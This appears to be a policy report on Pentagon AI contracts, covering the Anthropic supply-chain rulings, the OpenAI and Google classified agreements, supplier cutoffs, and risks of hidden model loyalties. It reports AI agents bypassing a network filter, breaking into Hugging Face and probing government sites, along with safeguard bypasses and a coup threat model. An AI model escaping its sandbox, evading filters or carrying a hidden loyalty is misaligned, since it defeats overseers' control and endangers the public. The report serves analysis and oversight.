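| Outcome for Anthropic | Lin struck down the designation | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation |

Lin read the older law as a law against secret sabotage, partly because of its history. Congress passed it out of concern about counterfeit parts and malicious code, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Lin saw no reason to expect that a company that argued publicly about its contract terms would then secretly sabotage its product.

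The D.C. Circuit asked a broader question, which made Anthropic's inability to reach an installed model less important. Judge Gregory Katsas relied on the company's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude" to prevent certain tasks, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. He concluded that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from performing functions the department considered authorised and necessary. An installed copy keeps its design, so any further change could arrive only with a later version, but the restrictions Anthropic had already trained into Claude needed no further action.

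Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Katsas also described a "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. This danger differs from the remote shutdown in Michael's memorandum, because training could make a model stop helping even if its supplier did not know that an operation was under way.

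According to Steptoe, the majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable, not whether such a failure was likely, and it resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. It accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but Huamani reports that the judges held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other law.

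A good practical argument for ignoring motive is that a commander whose system refuses an urgent request has the same problem whether the supplier was hostile or cautious. Thayer (2026) made a related criticism of Lin's decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He argued that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

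Every frontier model has some trained limits, so the majority's reading could cover any supplier whose restrictions interfere with what an agency wants to do. The National Law Review notes that the ruling may let the government use a law usually associated with hostile or compromised suppliers against domestic companies over restrictions in their technology. Officials would then decide which trained limits are unacceptable, and courts would check only whether the decision was reasonable.

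The two courts may also have had different accounts of an important incident. Steptoe reports that the majority relied on evidence that Anthropic had claimed a potential military operation would violate its terms. In the California case, Michael pointed to a question an executive had asked a software vendor, about a use that Michael thought the contract clearly permitted. If these are the same incident, the version before the D.C. Circuit made Anthropic look much closer to claiming a veto, because asking a vendor a question is not an attempt to stop anything.

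### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented and would have ruled for Anthropic. She wrote that the Pentagon could not use the 2018 law to exclude a company for "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Steptoe reports that she would have required malicious intent under the 2018 law, as Lin did under the older one. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government" and said she could see no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg Government.

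The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports the opposite in its case summary, writing that Henderson argues Anthropic "did fall" within the definition of a supply chain risk. The summary probably left out the word "not" by mistake. As written, it would have Henderson agreeing with the majority on the central point, and it does not fit the words that ABC News quotes.

The wording of the 2018 law partly supports each side. Congress had the older law available but chose "any person" instead of "an adversary", and courts usually assume that such a change is deliberate, which favours the majority. Henderson's reading is supported by the position of "otherwise manipulate" after "sabotage", because courts often interpret a general term in light of the specific ones before it. Congress could have chosen "any person" to cover saboteurs who are American or whose loyalties nobody can prove, without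 meaning to include a supplier that openly declines some kinds of work.

The majority seems right about the technology. A company that trains a model controls much of what it will do, and cutting off the company's access after delivery does not undo that. Henderson's reading seems a better guide to what should follow from that control, because the Pentagon has ordinary ways to stop buying from a company it disagrees with. The government replied that these would not cover Anthropic as a subcontractor, since Claude is often supplied as part of another company's system. Lin pointed to existing rules that restrict subcontracts with excluded companies. Those rules exempt off-the-shelf commercial products, so the government may have been right, but Michael had not mentioned the subcontracting problem in his memorandum.

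### After delivery and with each new version

Once the Pentagon has installed a copy of Claude Gov, Anthropic can no longer change its weights, read its prompts or turn it off. The usage policy still applies as a contract, but Anthropic would have difficulty knowing whether anyone was breaking it. Neither side can change the effects of training in the installed copy, so even if both agreed to remove a trained refusal, Anthropic would have to train and deliver another model.

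Anthropic regains much of its influence whenever the Pentagon wants a new version. The company again decides how to train the model, whether to offer it and on what terms. The Pentagon can test the new version, reject it or keep using the old one. The new version could contain a planted flaw, or it could refuse tasks the Pentagon wants done without anyone having intended sabotage.

The Pentagon can limit this influence by upgrading less often, but that would conflict with Hegseth's 30-day target for new models. An office that delays upgrading would also be using an older model, and would eventually have to upgrade if its cloud company retires old versions.

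An office that stays on an old version also keeps that version's refusals. An integrator may be able to work around some of them by rewriting the system prompt or sending certain requests to another company's model. Removing a refusal from the model itself would require further training, and an office that uses Claude through a partner's platform would normally need Anthropic to do it.

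## OpenAI's and Google's classified agreements

OpenAI and Google both agreed to let the Pentagon use their models for any lawful purpose, which Anthropic had refused to do. Their agreements for classified work differ mainly in who controls the safety filter. OpenAI says it runs its own filter and decides how the filter works, while Google has reportedly promised to adjust its filter when the government asks.

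OpenAI's terms are better documented than Google's. OpenAI has published several clauses. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (The Intercept, 2026) also draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, that were released through a freedom of information lawsuit. Most of what is known about Google's terms comes from one report in the technology publication The Information. Reuters said in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post that it could not verify that report.

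### The clauses OpenAI published

OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February 2026, the day Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic ran out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI said it would not support mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. The clauses it published are narrower than this list.

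Those clauses bar the Pentagon from letting the model control such weapons on its own, but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The main such rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". This flexible standard does not necessarily require a person to approve each strike, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive. In May, Emil Michael told a Senate hearing that the policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating", according to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026).

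OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change would not loosen the limits. The published text only partly supports this. It cites the 25 January 2023 version of the directive in a sentence about testing, but the sentence about human control has no date.

The company also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, whereas its agreement covers only models in the cloud. This argument works well for a drone that has to find its target after losing its radio link, but it is weaker for a weapon that stays connected or for a list of targets that an officer approves in a few seconds.

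On surveillance, the first version of OpenAI's agreement barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information and required the Pentagon to follow existing law. That left a gap, because agencies can sometimes buy data that they would need a warrant to demand. On 2 March OpenAI announced an amendment that prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring of U.S. persons or nationals", including with personal data bought from companies.

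OpenAI added that the department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. The two clauses OpenAI published that day do not mention the NSA. The Intercept (2026) quoted Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, who did not believe the contract contained such an exclusion because it would keep OpenAI's tools out of urgent intelligence work on the war with Iran. Carson mentioned no inside knowledge, and Anthropic partly funds a political group he co-founded. OpenAI could answer him by publishing the clause.

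### Who runs OpenAI's safeguards

OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety software and is not giving the Pentagon models without safety training. The cleared staff it has promised are to include safety researchers as well as engineers.

The released papers confirm only some of this. An amendment dated 27 February provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, which run operations in the field. The Intercept describes their job as helping officials install and use the system. The engineers might notice misuse, but the unredacted text does not make them responsible for looking for it. The government completely redacted the amendment's "System Oversight" section.

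OpenAI describes the deployment as "cloud-only," a term that does not specify who owns the machines. At the time of the announcement, OpenAI was not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. If the models run in the air-gapped cloud that Michael said secret work needs, whoever controls that network would have to let in each new version of the filter. OpenAI may therefore decide what the filter should do, while the government or a cloud company decides when to install it.

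Even so, the Pentagon seems to have given OpenAI more continuing control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, whose monitor can score a prompt but cannot block it. Three days after the OpenAI deal, Michael signed his memorandum warning that Anthropic might alter Claude during a military operation. A company that can update a blocking filter on a live system is closer to being able to do that. The Pentagon may have trusted OpenAI more, but its choice suggests that it objected less to a supplier's technical control than to Anthropic's contract terms.

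OpenAI claims its safeguards are stronger than those of other companies. It says those companies have reduced their technical guardrails for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. This description is partly accurate for Claude Gov, since Anthropic cannot use software to enforce its usage policy there. But it omits the refusals Anthropic trained into the model, which work even when no one is monitoring its use.

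The Pentagon wanted fewer refusals from OpenAI as well. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that one of the released contract documents called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say the document was a draft, and OpenAI says it rejected the wording. The Intercept, which is suing OpenAI over copyright in a separate case, had requested only final contracts, and none of the released documents was marked as a draft. OpenAI and the Pentagon had also signed a document on 6 February accepting an expanded contract with the same version number as the disputed document.

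A government lawyer confirmed that the clause was in the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the department needed more time to investigate. The denial is plausible because an agency can easily release the wrong file, but only the signed contract would show whether the clause was included. Even if the clause appeared only in a draft, it shows that the department did not think a legal right to use the model was enough if the model kept refusing.

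### What Google reportedly accepted

Google began from a stricter position. In mid-April, it had proposed terms that would bar the use of Gemini for domestic surveillance and for autonomous weapons without a human in the loop, according to *Google, DOW in Talks to Deploy Gemini AI in Classified Settings* (Host, 2026). It was already willing to allow all other lawful uses.

The agreement Google signed later that month allows "any lawful government purpose", according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, which summarised The Information's report. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) confirmed through its own source that the agreement permits all lawful use. According to the reported text, the system "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight".

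Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told The Information that this phrasing has no legal force. It indicates that Google would not welcome such a use but does not make that use a breach of contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice said that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person to intervene between the identification of a target and the order to fire. If the press described Google's April proposal accurately, the company made substantial concessions in about two weeks.

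The agreement also reportedly gives Google no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making" and requires it to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. The claim about filters is less certain than the one about lawful use. Axios and The Decoder both attribute it to The Information. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, repeated it in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), but he may have been relying on the same article. Google did not address the filters in the replies that these outlets quote.

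A procedure that lets the government have filters changed helps a commander whose legitimate request keeps getting blocked, but an official could also use it to get a safeguard removed for a bad reason. Fudan University notes that non-disclosure clauses may prevent a company from revealing whether it has adjusted a filter on a classified network.

It is also unclear where Gemini runs. Google told Reuters that it was giving the Pentagon access to commercial models through a programming interface, which lets other software send requests to a model. The models behind that interface could run in Google's government cloud or on the air-gapped equipment it sells.

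| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Company statement, published clauses, redacted contract papers | Press reports and short company statements |
| Where the model runs | In a cloud, not on devices in the field | On classified networks; the type of machine is not public |
| Who controls the safety filter | OpenAI, by its own account | Google, but it must reportedly make changes the government requests |
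| Company staff | Cleared engineers and safety researchers | No role reported in running the classified system |
| Surveillance of Americans | Contract bars it if deliberate, including with purchased data | "Not intended for" mass surveillance |
| Autonomous weapons | Contract bars them where law or policy requires human control | "Not intended for" them without "appropriate human oversight" |
| If the company thinks the government broke a term | It may end the contract | No veto; any right to end the contract is not public |

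### An example: purchased location data

Suppose a Pentagon office has bought location records from a data broker, which collected them from phone apps. The office wants a model to search the movements of several million Americans for phones that were at two recent protests.

OpenAI's original terms might have allowed this. The office could have argued that it bought the data legally and that a search for two events was not "unconstrained". The amended terms should prohibit it, because they cover deliberate tracking with purchased data. The office's lawyers could still argue that records with a device number but no name are not "identifiable". If the office were instead looking for foreign agents near an embassy, it could say that it had not deliberately targeted the Americans in the data. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept that limiting the ban to "intentional" surveillance was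 a "get out of jail free card".

OpenAI's filter could block a request that mentioned Americans or protests. It would probably miss a request for a program that groups coordinates by time and place, because that looks like ordinary logistics work. The office could then run the program on its own computers.

If an OpenAI engineer stationed with the office had access to that particular project, she might recognise it, refuse to help and report it to cleared colleagues, but she could not tell the public about classified work. OpenAI could then end the contract, but it would have to claim a breach that the department's lawyers might deny. OpenAI would also know what had happened to Anthropic, and that Trump's June memorandum calls for contract clauses to stop suppliers from disabling a system.

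Google's agreement would leave the decision almost entirely to the government. If the office's lawyers considered the analysis legal, it would count as a lawful government purpose. Google could cite the sentence about mass surveillance to complain, but on Bullock's reading the government would not have breached the agreement. If the filter blocked the request, the office could ask Google to change the filter. Google would learn something from being asked if its own engineers had to make the change, but it is unclear from the press reports whether Google could refuse.

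Google's staff would have little other chance to notice what one office was doing with its data. Under the company's 2025 agreement, its experts brief officials, lead seminars on responsible AI and take part in tabletop exercises, none of which would show them this. Either company's model might refuse the task because of its training, but the office could try splitting the task into smaller steps that look harmless.

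OpenAI therefore has more chances to notice the surveillance and object to it, although all of them could fail. The same access could also let a faction inside OpenAI use the filter to obstruct legitimate work. Google's terms reduce that risk but depend much more on the honesty of the officials who request changes.

### The critics and the replies

More than 600 Google employees wrote to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on the day Google signed. They argued that the company should refuse all classified work because it could not know how the military used its models on classified networks. A Google spokesperson answered that the company remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". This reply repeats the disputed wording and does not address the employees' argument that Google could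 not know how its models were used.

Turner later resigned. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), he wrote that Google's restrictions were "even weaker than OpenAI's". *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported in October that two researchers had left and cited BBC reporting that others had left or were preparing to. Google kept the agreement despite the departures.

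Anthropic had said publicly that the contracts it had seen from the Pentagon would not uphold its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei's objection that existing surveillance law was not written with AI in mind applies to any contract based on lawful use. OpenAI responds that its filter, cleared staff and cloud-only deployment protect the limits where the law might not. It also said the Pentagon had made clear that it considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it.

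Engadget relayed a claim that the Pentagon had offered Anthropic the same "compromise" and that Anthropic had rejected it. OpenAI said it did not know why Anthropic had failed to reach such a deal, and that it had asked the government to offer every company the same terms. Google's reported terms are looser than OpenAI's, so either the department did not offer Google the same terms or Google did not insist on them.

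In a letter to Hegseth dated 6 July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) requested the full terms of all eight classified agreements that the Pentagon had announced in May, including changes proposed during negotiations. She asked whether the terms were identical, whether any company had received an offer that Anthropic had not, and whether OpenAI's wording on 1 May was the same as on 28 February. OpenAI had announced one change between those dates, so the answer to the last question would have to be no unless the department was working from the amended text.

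Warren also asked whether the Pentagon buys commercial location data, whether it uses AI to analyse such data, and whether the contracts allow "incidental, non-targeted surveillance". She gave Hegseth until 20 July to reply. In her view, permission for all lawful uses leaves room for serious violations of civil liberties, because the department already acquires large commercial datasets that include Americans' personal information. She wrote that the department had given Congress no details of the contracts beyond the permission for all lawful uses, despite a request in March.

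Much of what she requested was still secret in September. The public could not read OpenAI's oversight section, any clause excluding the NSA, or the procedure for ending the contract. The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release Google's and xAI's classified agreements. The papers it had received from those two companies contained no oversight section, but they mostly concerned the earlier prototype work, so the classified agreements may have one.

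## Suppliers that altered or cut a live service: Grok, Microsoft and Starlink

Anthropic cannot reach a copy of Claude that the Pentagon has installed, but a company that runs its own online service can change or stop it for every user at once. Several companies did so between 2022 and 2026. They used the same kind of control that a supplier has over a government's online chatbot, although few of the people affected were officials using a language model, and one of the services was a satellite network.

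### Grok in May and July 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok began posting replies on X about "white genocide" in South Africa, the claim that white people there are victims of an organised campaign of killing. Some of these replies went to people who had asked about baseball. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one podcast that had wanted a player's statistics. xAI later said that someone had changed the reply bot's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time to make it give a specific response on a political topic.

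xAI already had a review process for such changes, but the person got around it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company promised new checks on its employees. It did not say what had happened to the staff involved, Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported. The replies stopped within a few hours and someone deleted many of them, but xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. It had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February.

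As a remedy, xAI started publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Outsiders could therefore see that over the 4 July weekend xAI had told Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Late on 7 July the company installed another update. Grok then praised Adolf Hitler, made generalisations about people with Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler".

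xAI said the second update had changed code that runs before the bot, not the language model itself. For 16 hours, old code had made Grok susceptible to posts by X users, including extremist ones (The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*). Publishing the system prompt would not have revealed this change. Grok's account on X stopped posting on the evening of 8 July, but people could still use the chatbot privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*.

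Elon Musk, who runs xAI, gave a different explanation on 12 July. He wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming in from the underlying model, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). Both accounts could be true, since Musk may have been describing a general tendency of the model and xAI the specific trigger. The difference matters to a government customer because a separate government version might not contain the faulty code but would probably share any problem in the weights.

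Neither incident can have affected the government version of Grok, because xAI did not launch it until 14 July. The company announced its Pentagon award the same day (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*). It planned to build custom models for national security customers and run them in classified environments, separate from the public bot. But if a military version draws on live posts from X, as envisaged in the December agreement with the Pentagon, extremist or planted posts could influence its answers too.

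Users caught both changes quickly because Grok posts in public and the answers were bizarre. An employee who wanted to influence officials would be more careful and might alter only the answers about one country or politician. On GenAI.mil each answer normally goes to one person, who may have no reason to compare it with anyone else's. Someone who distrusted Grok in July 2025 could open another chatbot in a minute, but a military office that has since built its routines around Grok would need longer.

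### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025, *The Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency similar to the NSA, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) says the unit began doing this in 2022 because its own computers could not hold the calls of an entire population. A Dutch data centre held as much as 8,000 terabytes of the recordings, according to a *Guardian* article reprinted in the *Irish Examiner* as *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*.

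Microsoft had reviewed its work for the Israeli military earlier that year and said in May that it believed it had kept its human rights commitments. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* argues that this review cleared the company partly because the best-informed people had told Microsoft the least. After the *Guardian* article, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. Microsoft (2025) noted that its standard terms already prohibited storing data from mass surveillance of civilians.

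Microsoft had promised to protect its customers' privacy, so the investigators examined the company's own accounts, documents and messages rather than the customer's files. They found evidence that the customer had used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. This evidence supported parts of the article. Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not access. The privacy rule that protects an agency's secrets from its cloud company also makes it hard for the company to notice misuse. In this case, Microsoft noticed the misuse after about three years, through a leak to journalists.

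On 25 September, 50 days after the article, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the company had disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions, including particular cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, released in June 2026, says the company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms.

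Most of the relationship seems to have continued. In the same document, Microsoft said it provided the ministry with software, professional services, Azure and AI services such as translation, and that it helped defend Israel's networks. Microsoft has not disclosed exactly which services it cut, according to Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure*, so outsiders cannot tell how much the unit lost.

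The cut probably did little to stop the surveillance. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the article. Intelligence sources told *The Guardian* that the unit planned to move them to Amazon's cloud, and neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to its request for comment. Israeli officials said they had backed up the data in advance and that the military had lost no operational capability. They had an obvious reason to play down the damage, but the timing supports their account. Several companies sell large amounts of storage, and the unit had seven weeks to find another supplier. It is less clear how the unit replaced the AI services.

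Microsoft presented the decision as a matter of principle, saying it does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians in any country. Employees and investors also put pressure on the company, and IHRB reports that storing the data in Europe had exposed it to EU law. Microsoft had always prohibited this use, so the publicity probably explains the timing of its decision.

Berger, a legal scholar at Stanford, argues that companies may have to act as a check on surveillance because courts tend to defer to security agencies in wartime. He also worries that a company could use this power to end a lawful and justified programme, and that agencies might stop relying on private suppliers, especially foreign ones. He suggests that US lawmakers consider giving the federal government a say in such decisions. That could restrain a reckless company, but an allied government would then depend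 on Washington's approval as well as the company's.

Microsoft has since promised stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts and has given employees an anonymous way to report concerns. Stricter reviews would also help governments, because an agency can plan around a refused contract more easily than around losing a service after storing three years of data on it.

### Starlink over Kherson

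SpaceX's Starlink provides satellite internet, which Ukraine's army has relied on since Russia's invasion in 2022. According to a Reuters investigation reprinted by Insurance Journal (2025), Elon Musk ordered a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson around 30 September 2022, during a Ukrainian offensive. Three people familiar with the order said staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals.

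During the outage, Ukrainian troops lost contact with each other and with their surveillance drones, and artillery crews had trouble aiming. A Ukrainian military official said that an attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav failed as a result, although Ukraine later retook the town. One signals specialist remembered the outage lasting several hours, while a drone expert elsewhere in the south remembered several days. The soldiers could not tell whether the cause was a technical fault, sabotage or something else. Ukrainian officials called the Pentagon but got few explanations.

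SpaceX called the Reuters report "inaccurate" but did not identify any errors. In March 2025 Musk had written that Starlink would never turn off its terminals, however much he disagreed with Ukraine policy (Zadorozhnyy, in *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*). The evidence for the outage is stronger than that for the order, because named Ukrainians described losing their connections, while the account of Musk's instruction comes from three anonymous people.

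A different decision that September, about Starlink coverage in Crimea, is better known. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, wrote that Musk had switched off coverage there to prevent an attack on Russian ships. Musk replied that Crimea had never had coverage and that he had refused a request to provide it. Isaacson conceded that his account was flawed. Fortune (2023) reported that when the story came out that year, US senators asked why a government official had not made the decision.

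The three sources for the Kherson order believed that Musk feared a Ukrainian advance would provoke a Russian nuclear attack. Some senior US officials also worried that Russia might carry out its threats. The order may have been an attempt to prevent a nuclear attack. But if the report is accurate, one businessman made that judgment during a battle, without the knowledge of the troops who depended on him.

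Ukraine had no comparable service to switch to. Even in 2025, Starlink had more than 7,900 satellites and its closest competitor in low orbit had about 650. The Pentagon did not sign its own contract for Starlink coverage in Ukraine until mid-2023. An earlier contract might have given officials someone to call and a claim for damages, but SpaceX would still have operated the network.

A software fault can cut troops off from a service just as a supplier's order can. On 24 July 2025 Starlink failed worldwide for several hours because of an internal software problem. A Ukrainian commander reported that it was down along the entire front, then reported about two and a half hours later that it was working again.

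An owner can also use the threat of a cutoff as leverage. During a quarrel with Trump in June 2025, Musk said he would decommission the spacecraft that takes NASA's astronauts to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat, but two people told Reuters that NASA's lawyers had felt they had to examine whether it amounted to notice that SpaceX was ending the contract. SpaceX now also makes Grok. Musk probably has less direct control over a version of Grok in a separate military environment than over the Starlink satellites, but he could still withhold new versions.

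### Two interruptions in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later it disabled both for every customer because a US government export-control order barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic, from using the models. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it shut everyone out because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately.

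The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time without details of the security concern, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by Willison (2026). It followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic said several of its older models and some competitors' models could do the same, and objected that a narrow weakness did not justify recalling a product. The government had reason to be cautious about a model that shared its weights with one of the most capable hacking tools available, but Anthropic's comparison suggests this weakness added little danger.

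The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days, with a new safety filter that Anthropic had trained while working with the government. The filter blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. When it blocks a request, the service notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

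Any agency that had started using Fable 5 during its first three days would have lost it, because the suspension covered all customers. Anthropic's account does not mention government users. Agencies could still use the company's other models, and the copies of Claude Gov on Pentagon systems predated Fable 5. The interruption therefore probably disrupted their work little, though it would have disrupted it far more if they had already built systems around the new model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to consider whether they need ways to check nationality. Such checks might have allowed Anthropic to keep serving American officials.

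OpenAI itself decided to pause some of its work after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. It stopped its most capable models from running code in its research clusters. It also paused some training for two weeks, as OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explained in August. These measures applied to research, so they should not have interrupted customers' services.

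In September OpenAI announced a broader pause, covering training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had bypassed a network filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. "Tool use" could include agents that customers run as well as OpenAI's own experiments, so it is unclear whether any government user lost a function. Pentagon engineers keep the military version of ChatGPT separate from the commercial one, which makes an interruption to the military version less likely.

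*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, under OpenAI's new procedures, staff must pause a training run or evaluation if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a safety alert is a false alarm. This rule is sensible for an experiment, but if OpenAI applied it to a live government service, a false alarm that took an hour to investigate could stop officials' work.

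### Principle, mistake, safety and an owner's wish

| Event | Main reason | Who decided | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink over Kherson, 2022 | Owner's wish, reportedly | Musk | Hours or days |
| Grok, May 2025 | An insider's wish | Someone who bypassed xAI's review | A few hours |
| Grok, July 2025 | Mistake, according to xAI | xAI | 16 hours |
| Starlink worldwide, July 2025 | Mistake | Nobody; software failed | Several hours |
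| Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025 | Principle, under public pressure | Microsoft's management | No end date announced |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Safety | US government; Anthropic extended the cut to all users | 19 days |
| OpenAI's research pause, summer 2026 | Safety | OpenAI | Two weeks for some training |

These reasons can be hard to tell apart. Musk's reported order was a private person's decision, but he may have considered it a matter of safety. Microsoft's decision followed a written rule and weeks of review, and the customer could respond before the company explained itself publicly. People who disagree about Gaza or Ukraine could still agree that Microsoft's process is a better way to make such a decision, but it gives a customer that is breaking the rules time to move its data.

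Trump's June memorandum requires contract clauses against disabling a system. Such a clause would prohibit a supplier from cutting service, whether on principle or on its owner's whim. It would do little about a software fault or a rogue employee, who is already breaking the company's rules. Without a safety exception, a supplier might have to leave a dangerous model running. But a broad exception would let a company that wanted to stop for another reason claim that the model was unsafe, so officials would need to see its test results or incident reports.

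Officials may also learn about a change too late. GSA's contract clause gives suppliers seven calendar days to report a material change that makes a model's answers worse or weakens its safeguards. The July update to Grok was live for 16 hours. If the same thing happened to a civilian agency's chatbot, the supplier could meet the deadline by telling the agency six days after the change had ended.

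## Could control be planted in a model before delivery?

When the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, it relied on the fact that a supplier can influence a model through training. Anthropic had told the Pentagon about the limits it trained into Claude. Another supplier, or a few people working for one, could secretly train a model to serve their own interests. Researchers call this a hidden or secret loyalty, and some worry it could help a small group seize power.

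### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which the research organisation Forethought published in April 2025. They were mainly concerned with future AI that is more capable than people at most work. Their argument has five steps:

1. Anyone who seizes power illegally needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to run the ministries, and engineers have to keep the networks working. Any of them can refuse, stall or warn others.
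2. Sufficiently capable AI could do these people's jobs, so their refusal would matter much less.
3. A few models would probably fill most of the jobs, because few companies can make the best models and anyone with the weights can run many copies.
4. Whoever trains or instructs those models can prepare their obedience in advance.
5. A small group, or even one person, could therefore stage a coup without first winning over many supporters.

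Davidson and his co-authors describe three risk factors. The first is AI openly loyal to office-holders, so that a president or general could give it orders that human staff would refuse. The second is hidden loyalties, for example in military robots that pass their security tests and later take part in a coup. The third is exclusive access, where a few people in a company or government can use AI for weapons design, strategy, persuasion or hacking that nobody else can match.

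A hidden loyalty requires deceiving the buyer, but a model that openly obeyed the president in everything would not, and it would pass any test that the president's officials wrote for it. The Pentagon wants models that rarely refuse, yet a trained refusal is one of the few things in the software that might stop an official from using it unlawfully. An "any lawful use" clause would not replace that safeguard, because the people giving the orders would also judge what is lawful.

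Exclusive access already exists in a mild form. For safety reasons, Anthropic and the government both limited who could use Mythos. The same control would let someone with worse motives keep a powerful model for themselves.

### How far present use fits the argument

Many officials use AI, but few of the known uses replace anyone whose refusal could stop a coup. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites an Ernst & Young survey in which 64 percent of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. Most of the known uses are drafting and analysis. When a model drafts a job description or summarises drone footage, a person still decides what to do with the result.

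A model has authority to act if its output takes effect without anyone's approval, for example when it issues an order, moves money, grants network access or fires a weapon. The public knows little about models with this authority. The BBC's sources said that Claude helped identify possible targets in the war with Iran, but they did not mention a model ordering a strike. A classified system could still have more authority than they described.

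The number of people using AI models on classified networks is not public. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of a longer paper, goes too far when it claims that frontier models serve "millions of military personnel on classified networks". The Pentagon's figure of up to 2 million weekly users is for GenAI.mil, which handles controlled unclassified information.

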